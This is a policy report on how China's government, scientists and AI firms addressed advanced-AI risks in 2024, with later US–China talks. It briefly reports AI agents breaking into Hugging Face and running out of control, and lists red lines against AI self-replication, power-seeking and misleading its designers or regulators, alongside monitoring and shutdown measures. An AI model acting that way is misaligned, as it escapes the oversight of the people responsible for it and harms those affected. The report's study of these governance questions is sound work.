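# AI safety in China from April to September 2024

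## Chinese AI rules and the safety debate up to spring 2024

Between April and September 2024, China's diplomats, its ruling Communist Party, a state standards committee, a group of senior scientists and one leading AI company all took public positions on the dangers of advanced AI. The period stands out because concern about extreme risks, chiefly that people might lose the ability to correct or stop an AI system, reached so many parts of the Chinese system so quickly. None of the new documents immediately changed what a Chinese developer had to do before releasing a model, which was already set by rules from 2023. To understand the 2024 documents, readers need to know those rules, the bodies behind them and one ambiguous word.

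### Safety or security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English-language AI policy tends to keep apart. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by a Beijing social enterprise, uses "safety" for harm that AI systems may cause through accidents or misuse, and "security" for protecting the systems themselves from attack. *Anquan* also covers what regulators call content security, which means keeping illegal or politically unacceptable material out of AI output.

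For years senior Party leaders have repeated that China must ensure AI is "*anquan*, reliable and controllable". *Anquan* can mean "safe", which would make the phrase about systems doing what people intend, or "secure", which would make it a demand that China, rather than a foreign supplier or rival, control the technology. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, judges from the context that the leaders mostly meant national security and sovereign control. Readers who see only the translation "safe" may therefore mistake the phrase for a warning about runaway AI.

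### Who makes the rules, and how far they bind

The Party's Central Committee sets the direction for the whole state. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, ranks the documents from its full meetings, or plenums, among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. The State Council, China's cabinet, prepares draft laws for the legislature, and in June 2023 it announced plans for a national AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has day-to-day power over chatbots and has led the drafting of binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, provides the technical detail. It cannot punish anyone, and it drafts its texts with the companies that will have to follow them, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu AI.

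Three ministries are also involved in AI governance. The foreign ministry represents China in talks abroad. The science ministry handles research policy and ethics. The industry ministry oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that tests models and publishes a great deal on AI policy but issues no rules. According to Sheehan, several parts of the state compete to lead AI governance, so a statement from one ministry may not reflect the others' views.

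| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee | Directs Party and state bodies; a company has no new legal duty until a regulator or the legislature acts |
| Regulation | CAC, often with ministries | Binds companies, with penalties up to suspension of the service |
| National standard | Standardization Administration of China, from drafts by committees such as TC260 | Voluntary if its number begins with "GB/T", though regulators may use it as a yardstick |
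| Technical or guidance document | TC260 | No legal force of its own |

In practice, a technical document can affect a developer more than a Party decision does. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), released that February, is formally guidance. But TC260 wrote it to support a binding regulation and offered it to the regulator as a reference for judging services, so a company that wants approval has little reason to ignore it. The committee's English title uses "security" where Georgetown University's translators chose "safety". A voluntary national standard on the same subject, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), did not take effect until 1 November 2025.

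### How a chatbot gets approval

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the regulation took effect that August. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It does not cover companies and laboratories that build a model without offering it to the public. That exemption makes sense for a rule about public content, but it would leave a gap in a rule about loss of control, because a system can be dangerous without having public users.

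Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which introduced the filing, had asked for it within ten working days of a service's launch. In practice, the requirements for generative AI turned out to be heavier than the written rules suggest. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based on Chinese legal sources and on interviews with lawyers between April and June 2024, describes two parallel registrations. The old algorithm filing is largely a formality, but public-facing generative AI must also go through a second procedure, for large models, in which officials test the product before release.

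The second procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer assesses its own service, or pays an outside agency to do so, against TC260's February document. The assessment covers training data as well as output: in a manual sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, 96% must be free of the listed risks. The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal review sign the report.
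2. As part of that assessment the developer builds a question bank, which TC260 recommends should hold at least 2,000 questions, and checks the model's answers by hand, with keywords and with a classifier. Each check uses at least 1,000 questions, and 90% of the answers must pass. Another bank holds questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample. On a bank of questions it ought to answer, it may refuse no more than 5%.
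3. The developer sends the report, the questions, its list of blocked keywords and a set of test accounts to the provincial internet regulator. Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, asks for accounts both with and without the added moderation layer, which would let officials see how the model behaves when no filter stands in front of it.
4. The provincial regulator reviews the papers and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the developer changes the papers or the model and submits again.
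5. CAC reviews the case at national level, with a technical evaluation of its own, and issues a filing number.

Parts of this procedure are unclear. Some sources told Bit Wise that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said the offices only forward documents to Beijing. Both may be true in different provinces. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the procedure kept changing.

Observers also disagree about whether this process amounts to licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has cited lawyers who say that many firms now only register their assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence. Sheehan has argued that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The evidence favours Sheehan, because an agency that reviews a product before release and can hold it back indefinitely is in effect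 licensing it. A company still has no product on the market while it waits for acceptance, even if, as one lawyer remarked, nobody can really "fail" because a developer can always adjust the model and try again.

The number of approved generative AI services rose quickly, from 64 in December 2023 to 188 in August 2024, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) reports that CAC registered 238 services in 2024, bringing the total to 302 by the end of the year. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). CAC publishes only its approvals, so outsiders can't work out how many applicants it has held up or for how long.

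### What the tests measured

TC260 lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which range from inciting subversion to pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, and twelve cover commercial wrongs and the rights of individuals, such as copyright and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine. The bank of questions a model should answer includes China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by training its chatbot to refuse all political questions.

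The document covers models escaping human control in a single sentence of its general provisions, and none of the 31 risks is about it. Under that sentence, providers are to pay attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attached no test or pass rate to these instructions. Ng, who works at Concordia AI, pointed out the missing tests and noted that the first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, did not specify long-term risks.

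Ng also argued, more hopefully, that because the registry and the self-assessment already exist, regulators who became worried about biological weapons could tell developers to add them to the list. That seems right legally, but the same testers might not be able to do the work, since judging a model's help with a pathogen takes different expertise from judging its answers on Party history.

A voluntary test, the AI Safety Benchmark, went slightly further. CAICT and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body overseen by four central government departments, launched it in April 2024 to cover content security, data security and the ethics of science and technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) found that most of it dealt with ordinary content concerns, but that it also had questions on hazardous chemicals and on AI "consciousness", meaning whether a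 model appealed for rights or showed hostility to humanity. Answers to the consciousness questions show what a model writes about itself, which is weak evidence of how it would act if given tools and a goal. CAICT has continued the project, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a new round that includes automated tests of AI agents.

### How extreme risks entered the debate

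Chinese scientists had raised these dangers well before regulators did. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory and a dean at Peking University, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He and his co-authors described a system that improves itself until it far surpasses human thinking, and they concluded that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Western researchers had argued over the same scenario for years. According to Sheehan, the paper was notable because Gao was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body.

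In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry issued its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were not binding and came from a single ministry. Over the following year, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, but these dealt with online content.

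The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew more attention to both concerns, though not equally. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a commentary on newly translated Chinese texts, Arcesati and Creemers found that officials and state-linked experts were focused on undesirable content, national security and technological rivalry with the United States. The discussion among computer scientists was different. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University and perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, had touched on AI safety in lectures since about 2020 and now spoke of it more often and more urgently. In October 2023 he co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. They warned that unchecked AI could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity" and called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another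 co-author, Xue Lan, had chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms.

That same month Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules. It repeated a demand from one ministry's earlier ethics document that AI always remain under human control. In November China sent a vice-minister of science to the AI Safety Summit in Britain and signed the Bletchley Declaration with 28 other parties, including the United States and the European Union. The declaration calls for international cooperation on the risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Later that month Xi and President Biden agreed to hold government talks on AI. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed red lines for AI development.

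China had reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration even without conviction about AI safety, because the declaration imposed no new requirements and Chinese officials had often complained that others might shut them out of global rule-making. Sheehan therefore treats the signature as a marker rather than proof of conviction. Articles for a domestic audience are harder to explain as diplomacy. Gao wrote two in late 2023, for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's Publicity Department, warning Party readers of the "extinction of humanity". But the science minister, Yin Hejun, argued in an essay that "development is the greatest security" (*anquan*), and the government's annual work report in March 2024 promoted AI applications without mentioning advanced general AI.

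By Concordia AI's count, Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of frontier models by May 2024, up from about six a month in mid-2023. Most of the leading groups worked at universities. The government issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the six months to May 2024. Zhipu AI's and DeepSeek's descriptions of the safety work behind their latest models covered following human intentions and preventing harmful content, but reported no tests for more extreme dangers.

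## The Geneva talks and Zhipu's signature in Seoul

Officials from six Chinese Party and state bodies met an American delegation in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. They reached no agreement, and the talks lapsed until 2026, when they restarted at a much higher level. A week after the Geneva meeting, Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University, signed a safety pledge in Seoul alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The pledge was far more specific than anything the two governments said in public, but there is little sign that Zhipu carried it out.

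### Two accounts of one meeting

The meeting carried out what Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. According to the White House, Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Its other members came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. The Chinese foreign ministry, in an account translated by the blog Geopolitechs, named Yang Tao, head of its department for North America and Oceania, as co-chair. The science and industry ministries, CAC, the state economic planner and the Party's foreign affairs office also sent representatives.

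The two governments issued separate summaries the next day.

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The two sides exchanged views on how each manages it | Both sides recognised that AI brings risks as well as opportunities |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Global rules | More work towards a consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A leading role for the United Nations |
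| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed near San Francisco |

Only the Chinese summary presents the recognition of risk as a shared position. The statement is still weak, since both countries had said more when they signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. Neither summary mentions loss of control.

The complaints were more pointed, though the American one was vague. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the White House spokesperson did not say what kind of misuse the United States meant. The Associated Press article mentions China's surveillance system and some American lawmakers' fear that Beijing might back political deepfakes, but officials did not confirm that they meant either. China's complaint was clearer. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips,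 and in August 2023 Biden had signed an order limiting American investment in Chinese AI. Washington justified such controls partly by what China's military and security services might do with the technology, so the two complaints were part of the same dispute, which a meeting about safety was unlikely to settle.

The United States and China also disagreed about which forum should lead on AI governance. Keaten and Chan note that a leading UN role could sideline the United States. China was about to take its own AI resolution to the General Assembly.

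Geopolitechs described the result as very limited consensus, with no agreement or material outcome. Neither government had promised one. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, says that both had deliberately set low expectations and that the meeting was valuable mainly as a precedent.

Little has been published about the talks, and the attendance lists are limited evidence. RSIS describes the delegates as mid-level officials. Yang managed relations with Washington, while both American chairs worked on technology, which suggests that Beijing treated the meeting at least partly as diplomacy. The CAC, which approves Chinese chatbots, attended along with five other bodies, but the list doesn't show whose view prevailed. Neither side listed its defence ministry, so a detailed discussion of weapons seems unlikely.

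Some accounts also say that Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, was in the American delegation. The White House statement does not name her, but it lists the Commerce Department, which housed the institute. If she attended, the Americans had someone who could discuss model testing, but her presence would not show that the two sides discussed it or that China had brought anyone who did similar work.

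### Nuclear weapons, then silence

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing in late August 2024 and reviewed the Woodside commitments, including the one on AI, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi. The Chinese account of the visit mentioned holding a second round of AI talks at a suitable time, but the two governments never held it under Biden.

The two governments did reach one agreement. At a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. RSIS had proposed in May that the next talks cover this subject. The United States had committed itself to human control in 2022, and a State Department official had just urged China to do the same. RSIS considered the matter urgent because China's arsenal was growing fast, from an estimated 410 warheads in 2023 to about 500 in early 2024, though the United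 States still had 3,708.

This was the first time the two countries had jointly set a limit on a use of AI. The limit covers only the final decision, not software that interprets radar warnings or recommends targets, and a leader with minutes to decide might depend heavily on such software. The presidents also announced no means of checking compliance.

Biden left office two months later. RSIS had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, and the two governments held almost no dialogue on AI through 2025.

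### The talks restart

Trump and Xi agreed on a new AI dialogue at their summit in May 2026. It began that September in New York, during a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, which is consistent with the Geneva talks being the first overall. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the new dialogue, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

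Both men far outrank the officials who met in Geneva, and either can take a proposal directly to his president. But they also negotiate tariffs. If the same people handle AI and trade, the AI talks may suffer when trade talks go badly, or one side may give them up in exchange for trade concessions.

Days later Xi made a state visit to Washington. The two governments announced that the dialogue would meet again by November and that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the White House, as reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the agreement from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls it artificial intelligence throughout. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set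 up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

Neither summary of the Geneva talks in 2024 mentioned loss of control, but officials later wanted to negotiate about it. Bessent said he wanted protocols for the main AI risks. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* records his examples, which were AI agents that run out of control and non-state actors, including in cyberspace. He was speaking two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he blamed OpenAI's management for the break-in. Chinese commentary also raised the danger of losing control. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces an article in which Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, asks what model behaviour should count as a serious loss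 of control.

The incident channel had no operating rules yet. Berkowitz notes that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The account Yuyuan Tantian listed much the same gaps, and added how quickly to report and what happens if a country keeps quiet. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to work on specifics in November. The question of what happens if a country keeps quiet looks the hardest to settle, because a government that reports an accident at one of its leading laboratories also shows its rival what that laboratory can do.

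Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, argues that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and that the two countries should next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had suggested the two sides share methods of testing advanced models. This is a milder proposal, since sharing methods wouldn't oblige either side to use them. China already tests public chatbots before release, though mostly for content, whereas Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

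That difference was clear when the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent returned with one result, saying in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, that the leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

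If both governments keep the pledge, it goes well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell how far, because Bessent described it in two ways in the same interview. He first spoke of "any military decisions", but elsewhere said only that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Only the broader version would clearly cover a drone choosing its target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

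The old complaints persisted. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said an American lead was the best defence against them. It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue as a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

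### What Zhipu promised

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 followed the Bletchley summit and added promises from companies. The British and South Korean governments announced these on the first day, and the text appears in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had already signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing that March. The British government later added more organisations to the list, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

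Under the commitments, a signatory assesses the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also sets thresholds in advance for severe risks it would consider intolerable. One threshold might be a model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The company then explains what safeguards will keep its models below these thresholds and what it will do if they fail. If no safeguard is enough, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

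Signatories were to publish all this, in a safety framework focused on severe risks, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, although the text encourages it to consult outsiders, including its home government. A company could therefore keep every promise and still run large risks if it set its thresholds high enough. The framework a company publishes under the pledge matters more than its signature, because outsiders can later judge the company against it.

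China's government signed neither the leaders' Seoul Declaration nor the ministers' statement, the summit's intergovernmental texts. Zhipu's signature is therefore weak evidence of official policy. Beijing did not stop a prominent company from joining a Western-led pledge, but that does not amount to endorsing it.

Zhipu appears to have missed the Paris deadline. In December 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks of this kind. The list included Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi, but not Zhipu or Mistral AI of France, which had also signed in Seoul. METR may have overlooked a document in Chinese, and Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai, may have published a framework since.

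In January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named firms, saying its research helped China's military. Zhipu rejected the charge. There is no evidence that the listing caused the missed deadline, though it can't have made a Western-led pledge more attractive to other Chinese firms.

### What other Chinese companies said

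In June 2024 the heads of four Chinese AI start-ups discussed safety at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research institute. They treated extreme risks as a serious subject but not as an emergency. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI thought safety was perhaps not the most urgent current problem but needed preparation, because models would keep growing more capable. Li Dahai of ModelBest said that safety work still mostly concerned content. He compared current models to read-only files, because their internal settings do not change after training, and expected the danger to grow when models could update themselves and run inside robots. Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan distinguished ideological security from the safety of human civilisation; the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. Zhang Peng of Zhipu brought up the Seoul commitments his company had just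 signed.

Later events have weakened Li's argument the most. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 needed tools, a network connection and a goal, but they did not need to rewrite themselves or have a body.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the government-supervised body behind the AI Safety Benchmark. Zhipu signed, as did DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, none of which had signed in Seoul. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them as a hostile user would, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about how their models work, and support research on the safety of frontier systems.

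Much of this overlaps with what Western companies had promised, and it covered China's most important developers. But the December text left out the parts of the Seoul commitments that could stop a release. It set no thresholds for intolerable risk, and its signatories did not promise to publish a framework or to withhold a model they could not make safe. A company could meet most of it by extending work that CAC's approval process already required. Zhipu signed both, so its Seoul commitments went further than what the rest of the Chinese industry promised in December.

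## The Shanghai Declaration and the scientists' statement in Venice

China's government signed neither of the intergovernmental texts at Seoul. Six weeks later it was promoting the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai issued on 4 July 2024. The declaration is largely about sharing AI and giving every country a say in its rules. In September, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice and published a separate plan. They wanted governments to be able to stop a dangerous model before its release.

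### Who issued the declaration

The declaration's official status is unclear. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, but the Chinese foreign ministry's *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) says only that "the conference issued" the text. TechNode's *Shanghai authorities call for reviewable and trustworthy AI tech* (2024) reports that Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, released it. The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO (2024), lists the foreign, science and industry ministries, the Party's cyberspace office and the Shanghai government among the hosts. Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) accordingly treats the declaration as China's own position. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, calls it an extension of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

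The ministries issued the declaration through a conference rather than under their own names. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) uses "we" throughout without defining it. Thome's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) refers to "signatories", but the declaration lists none. The declaration is good evidence of what China wanted other countries to accept, but it doesn't commit any government, including China's, to anything.

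### What it would have states do

The declaration has five parts, on developing AI, keeping it safe, governing it, involving the public and improving people's lives. The part on development is the longest. It calls on countries to share research, distribute AI infrastructure fairly and avoid "technical barriers", almost certainly a reference to American export controls. The declaration also says that each country may write AI laws to suit its own conditions, and that foreign suppliers should obey them. Under that principle, foreign chatbots would have to follow China's content rules in China, and Chinese companies would have to follow European law in Europe.

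The safety part begins with data security and privacy, then turns to misuse. It calls on countries to prevent hacking and malware, to fight the use of AI for disinformation, and to keep terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from using AI for illegal activities. It also calls on them to develop AI that people can review, monitor and trace. It encourages countries to set up ethics reviews and a testing system based on levels of risk, and industry to write its own rules.

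The Shanghai Declaration gives less attention to human control than a quick reading suggests. It lists "controllability" among the qualities AI should have, but its clause on "human decision-making and supervision" is about using AI tools to prevent AI risks. It does not describe a system that people can no longer correct or stop, and it does not mention biological weapons.

The testing clause is the one that could have had force, but the declaration sets no capability at which a developer must stop and no test that a model must pass. It assigns nobody to check compliance and attaches no consequence to ignoring it. Governments that want strict testing and those content with very little could both cite it in support.

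The Shanghai Declaration is more definite on governance. It supports the United Nations as "the main channel" and calls for a greater voice for developing countries. The remaining two parts call for public consultation on AI decisions and for the use of AI in fields such as health care, education and elderly care.

### The capacity-building campaign

Three days before the declaration, China had won a much more formal endorsement for part of this agenda. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is a resolution about helping poorer countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and technology to use AI. The Assembly's record shows that it adopted the resolution without a vote. Concordia AI counts more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. In March, China had co-sponsored an American resolution on "safe,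 secure and trustworthy" AI.

The United States could support the resolution without giving up much, because the text excludes military AI and encourages technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so a country with advanced chips can still refuse to sell them. The resolution also gives the UN a smaller role than the Shanghai Declaration does. Member states supported a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation, which is much less than making it the main channel for governing AI. The resolution does not mention loss of control.

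Foreign Minister Wang Yi took the campaign further on 25 September 2024 by announcing an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at a meeting that China and Zambia jointly held in New York. The plan has five "visions" and ten actions. According to *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he promised that China would keep AI under human control. He also said that AI should not become a tool for maintaining hegemony and that its governance belonged within the UN.

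Under the plan, a foreign ministry spokesman promised ten AI seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries, according to a report carried by NetEase. In October 2025, an Egyptian diplomat at one of the events counted three workshops since the resolution and called that "remarkably fast", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). His count may leave out other kinds of seminars, so it does not prove that China fell short.

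### The safety debate in Shanghai

Speakers at WAIC 2024 went further than the declaration. Concordia AI found that 15 of the 107 forums (14%) dealt with safety or governance, up from 10 of 133 (7.5%) the year before. Ministers and officials from more than 30 countries discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety at a roundtable. Wenhui Daily (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, reported that a forum on the opening day discussed international cooperation against the "extreme risks" of rapid AI development, although much of the article was about data security.

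Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued that safety should advance as fast as capability. He later published the idea as the "AI-45° Law", under which a developer should stay on the diagonal of a graph of safety against capability. Zhou also proposed yellow lines to warn of danger and red lines that no system should cross.

The graph is hard to use because there is no common unit for safety and capability. The paper that set out the law sorts safety methods into three layers. The simplest only bring a model roughly into line with human wishes, the next let people inspect and correct it, and the most advanced have the model reflect on its own values. In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Logogram questions parts of this sorting and says the paper points to research areas without giving a detailed plan.

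Zhou's laboratory followed up in July 2025 with a framework for managing severe risks, which set warning indicators and red lines for dangers such as cyberattack, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. In a technical report published the same month, the laboratory checked 18 leading models against them. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) describes this work as a concrete result of the 45-degree idea, but Concordia AI co-wrote the framework and so is not a neutral judge.

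Andrew Yao went further and proposed that researchers pursue "provably safe" artificial general intelligence, meaning systems whose safety rests on mathematical proof. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof would cover every case that met its assumptions. Researchers would still have to define "safe" mathematically and show that the assumptions hold outside the laboratory.

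### From red lines to enforcement

Yao was also one of the founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose members had agreed on a list of red lines in Beijing that March. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
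- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

Words like "unduly" and "substantially" need a measure before anyone can enforce them. IDAIS discussed enforcement at its third meeting, held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals.

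Under the emergency preparedness agreements, each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would meet in a new international body and agree on a minimum set of measures, including model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (warning signs that set off a response agreed in advance). A safety assurance framework would put the burden of proof on developers. Governments, philanthropists and companies would also pay into global funds for independent research on safety and on ways for countries to verify each other's claims. The scientists wanted these funds to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development.

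The assurance framework is the most developed of the three. For example, a company might have a new model that is good at finding flaws in software. The relevant red line is autonomous cyberattacks, and regulators have set an early-warning threshold below it, such as breaking into a copy of a small company's network without human help. The company's model can do this, so it faces stricter rules than a model that can't, which would need only limited further evaluation.

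The company now has to write a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Suppose it argues that the model will work only inside a closed network, with safeguards that make an escape extremely unlikely. It would have to estimate the probability of an escape and, for a sufficiently advanced system, also explain whether the company's managers have incentives to ignore a warning. Outside auditors then examine the company's staff, systems and records. The government could forbid further training or release until independent experts approve the case.

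After release, automated monitoring tests whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. If a customer breaks one, for example by connecting the model to the open internet, the software should shut the model down safely. Incidents go into a central database, where regulators can look for patterns that no single company would see.

The safety case is the weak point, because the signatories conceded that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control very advanced systems and that testing gives only a rough picture of a model. A regulator who applied the standard literally in 2024 might have had to refuse every model above the threshold. Some signatories might have accepted that result, but a government worried about falling behind would be tempted to lower the standard.

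### Where the two designs conflict

Both texts call for testing and international cooperation, and Zhou's yellow lines are similar to the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement. They differ on sovereignty. The Shanghai Declaration leaves each country free to regulate according to its own conditions. The Venice statement suggests that access to markets could depend on meeting global standards, so foreign markets might be closed to products from a state that refused to supervise its developers. Chinese diplomats could easily describe that as one of the technical barriers the declaration opposes.

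The two sides also used the phrase "public good" differently. In economics, a public good benefits everyone and nobody can be excluded from it, so each party is tempted to let others pay. The scientists applied the phrase to AI safety, which they wanted states to fund together while jointly accepting restraint. In 2025 the Chinese hosts of WAIC applied it to AI itself, which implies sharing the technology. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to assess how useful the concept is for AI safety.

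### Reading the Chinese signatures

The website *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists those who signed in Venice. Besides Yao, they included Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Other signatories were Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief scientist; Yang Yaodong of Peking University; He Tianxing of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Zhang HongJiang and Wang Zhongyuan of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

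None of the Chinese signatories could make commitments on behalf of the state. Their signatures suggest that officials tolerated the subject, because several worked for state-backed laboratories and would have taken a risk by signing something the leadership opposed. Logogram argues that Chinese experts have considerable freedom to speak on questions where the top leadership has not settled its view. If so, the signatures are better evidence of the scientists' own views than of Party policy.

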